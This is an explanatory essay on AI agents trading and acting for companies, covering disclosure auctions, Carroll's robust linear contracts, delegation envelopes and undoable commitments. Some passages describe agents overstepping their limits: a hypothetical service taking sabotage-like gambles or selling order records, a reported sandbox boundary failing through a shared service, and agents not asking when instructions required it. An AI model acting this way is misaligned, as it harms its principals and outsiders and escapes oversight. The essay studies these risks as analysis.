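| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
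| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

The losses came from greedier pricing rather than bad matching. Suppose a lot of seals is worth 100 to the buyer and costs the seller 40. With only a rough idea of each other's position, the buyer might bid 80 and the seller ask 60, and they trade at 70. If each knows the other's figure, the buyer might bid 50 and the seller ask 90, so they don't trade and lose the possible gain of 60. With full disclosure, sellers running on all ten models added larger markups to their costs, and buyers on nine of the ten offered less. For GPT-5.1, Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, the pairs that the rules matched could have produced more than 99% of the possible gain if the buyers' bids had met the sellers' asking prices.

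Full disclosure lowered auction results even when Erdogan and colleagues mixed models. Across all six pairings of four models, the drop was between 4.9 and 14.6 percentage points. But agents could name a price only once, so letting them revise their offers might recover some of the lost trades.

Exact figures did help when the hard part was finding a good deal. In negotiations over ten different resources, which allow an enormous number of possible exchanges, nine of the ten models did better with full disclosure than with coarse disclosure. GPT-5.1 rose from 63.8% to 80.4% of the possible gain. With two resources, the results were mixed. GPT-6 Sol fell from 97.7% to 90.8%, while Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 72.1% to 85.6%. Results were also nearly the best possible when a mediator received full information and proposed deals for both sides to accept or refuse.

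These results suggest that the pump company should want sellers to disclose their terms, and should be cautious about disclosing the most it would pay. They are not evidence against telling an agent about a clause it has never considered, because every agent in these markets knew who was playing and what could happen, and lacked only some of the values.

### Carroll's guarantee

A principal may also not know everything the agent it hires can do. Suppose the pump company pays an outside service to cut its costs. The company sees how much it saves but not what the service does. It knows of one action the service could take, which would save the company 100 and cost the service 25 in effort. The service may have other actions available, but the company doesn't know what they are or how likely they are.

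In *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, Carroll (2015) looks for the payment rule that guarantees the company the most in the worst case. One candidate pays the service half of what it saves. The known action would then leave the service with 50 − 25 = 25 on average, so it will never choose an action that leaves it with less. Since effort can't have a negative cost, the service's average pay must be at least 25. The company keeps as much as it pays out, so it also gets at least 25 on average, whatever other actions are available to the service.

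The same argument works for any share α. If the known action produces Y on average and costs c, the service can be sure of αY − c. For every dollar it pays, the company keeps (1 − α)/α dollars, so its guarantee is

(1 − α)/α × (αY − c) = (1 − α)Y − c/α + c

The slope of this expression is −Y + c/α², which is zero when α = √(c/Y). With Y = 100 and c = 25, the best share is √(25/100) = 1/2.

| Share paid to the service | What the service makes from the known action | What the company keeps if the service uses it | What the company is guaranteed |
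|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5 | 70 | 11.7 |
| 40% | 15 | 60 | 22.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 60% | 35 | 40 | 23.3 |
| 80% | 55 | 20 | 13.8 |

A company certain that there were no other actions would pay just over 25%, enough to cover the effort. The larger share protects it against actions it doesn't know about, because a service making 25 from honest work will ignore any alternative that pays less.

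Carroll proved that no other kind of contract guarantees more. Suppose, for example, that the company instead pays a bonus of 50 if the service saves at least 80, and nothing otherwise. The known action still leaves the service with 25. But the service may also have a gamble that takes no effort and saves 80 slightly more than half the time, and nothing otherwise. It would prefer the gamble, and the company would keep only about 15 on average.

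The guarantee is for a single fixed contract. A follow-up, *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, shows that the principal can raise the guarantee, sometimes by a very large amount, by choosing the service's share at random.

### When an unknown action can do severe harm

The derivation assumes that the worst possible result is a saving of zero. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in its research agenda that this assumption excludes actions such as corporate sabotage, which are what a principal should worry about with an AI agent.

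Suppose the service can take a gamble that requires no effort and saves the company 100 slightly more than half the time, but otherwise loses it 1,000. The service gets half of any saving and pays nothing towards a loss, so it takes the gamble, which earns it a little over 25 on average. The company loses about 475 on average. Carroll also assumes that the agent's pay can't fall below a fixed minimum, which seems realistic for software that owns nothing.

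If the company knows it can lose at most 1,000, it can adjust the contract to pay a share of the amount by which the result exceeds that worst case. Y in the formula then becomes 1,100, and the best guarantee is (√1,100 − √25)² − 1,000, or about −207. A company that judged contracts by their worst case would therefore do better not to hire the service.

The guarantee can also fail when the agent's private benefit from an unknown action is too large. Suppose such an action would save the company nothing but bring the service a private benefit of 80, perhaps from selling the order records. Even if the company handed over everything it saved, honest work would earn the service only 100 − 25 = 75. Carroll accepts that his model isn't suitable where such benefits could be very large, for example where an agent could steal everything it produces.

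The calculation counts harm to outsiders only if it appears in the company's accounts. A service that saved money by taking the hospital's seals would still receive its half share.

AISI treats as an open problem which arrangement is best when the harm could be severe and a principal can make it less likely only by accepting a less useful model. For now, no share of the savings will prevent a very bad action, so a company that fears one needs some other way to prevent it, such as withholding access to the records.

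### Smaller markets

A marketplace can also simplify the game by admitting a fixed set of members, limiting what they may offer, capping the value of a deal and announcing all of this to everyone. The agents would then be much more like the players in a textbook game, who know who is present and what can happen.

Anthropic's Project Deal was a market of this kind, and its small budgets limited how much a weaker agent could cost its owner. Microsoft built Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market where customers' agents deal with businesses' agents. Such markets make it safer to study agents, but good results in them are little evidence of how the same agents would treat a stranger.

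A marketplace's rules still need careful design. In the auctions run by Erdogan and colleagues, agents traded in a closed market with a fixed membership, and some lost more than a third of the possible gain because they knew each other's figures. A fixed closing date could also cause trouble, since announcing the last period made Chupilkin's agents attack each other more often. It might be better to let each relationship continue with a known probability instead.

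A boundary can also fail in practice. OpenAI meant to isolate its agents on ExploitGym, but a shared service connected them. Even a perfect boundary only limits who can take part, so the hospital could still lose its seals to a market it had never joined.

### Commitments that a company can undo

Loosemore advises organisations to put limits on the important actions themselves, because they may not be able to tell whether an agent is involved. He suggests a spending cap, a fresh request for the person concerned to confirm, a receipt and a way to undo the result.

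The right to undo a deal is useful against unlisted outcomes because somebody only has to recognise the problem in time, not predict it. In the earlier example, the agent chooses between two seal contracts, one at 90 and one at 80. If 40% of cheap contracts like the second contain a surprise that costs 30, the cheaper contract costs 80 + 0.4 × 30 = 92 on average, so the agent should choose the one at 90.

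Now suppose the company can cancel within a week for a fee of 1 and then buy at 90. If it discovers every surprise within the week, the cheaper contract costs 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 91 = 84.4 on average. If it discovers only half of them, the average is 88.2, still less than 90. Sellers might raise their prices to cover the risk of cancellation, which would reduce the advantage.

Cancellation can't reverse everything, because once the seller has shared the order records, the pump company's rivals have read them. A delay before the data clause takes effect would protect the company better than a refund afterwards.

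### Asking the principal first

An agent that is unsure of its authority can ask. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes a "delegation envelope", the set of actions that meet all the conditions the principal has approved. The agent acts on its own inside the envelope, asks at the boundary, and either refers the matter to somebody else or does nothing outside it. If the agent can only estimate whether an action meets the conditions, it goes ahead only when the probability is high enough, and more serious actions require a higher probability.

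The more a mistake would cost, the surer the agent should be of the company's approval before acting without asking. Let p be the probability that the company would approve, L the loss if the agent acts and the company would have refused, and k the cost of asking. Asking avoids an expected loss of (1 − p)L, so it is worthwhile when (1 − p)L is greater than k. If a question takes $20 of a manager's time and a mistake would cost $1,000, the agent should act alone only if it is at least 98% sure that the company would approve. If a mistake would cost $100,000, it should be at least 99.98% sure.

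An unaware agent may well be that sure, because if it has never thought of data sharing, the clause doesn't lower its estimate of p. The company could avoid relying on this estimate by listing the kinds of clause it accepts and telling the agent to ask about any others. The agent would then ask about the data clause even if nobody at the company had thought of data sharing either. This is a practical form of awareness of unawareness, since the agent treats an unfamiliar clause as a sign that its picture may be incomplete. However, the agent would also ask about many harmless clauses, and a manager who receives too many questions may start approving clauses without reading them.

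Liu's experiment showed that agents don't always ask when their instructions require it. A block in the software, like the one in *Preference Is Not Permission*, doesn't depend on the agent's judgement in the same way. Both experiments dealt with concerns or limits that somebody had already written down. A harder test would add a costly clause of a kind the instructions never mention, along with some harmless but equally unfamiliar ones, and count how often the agent asked about each.
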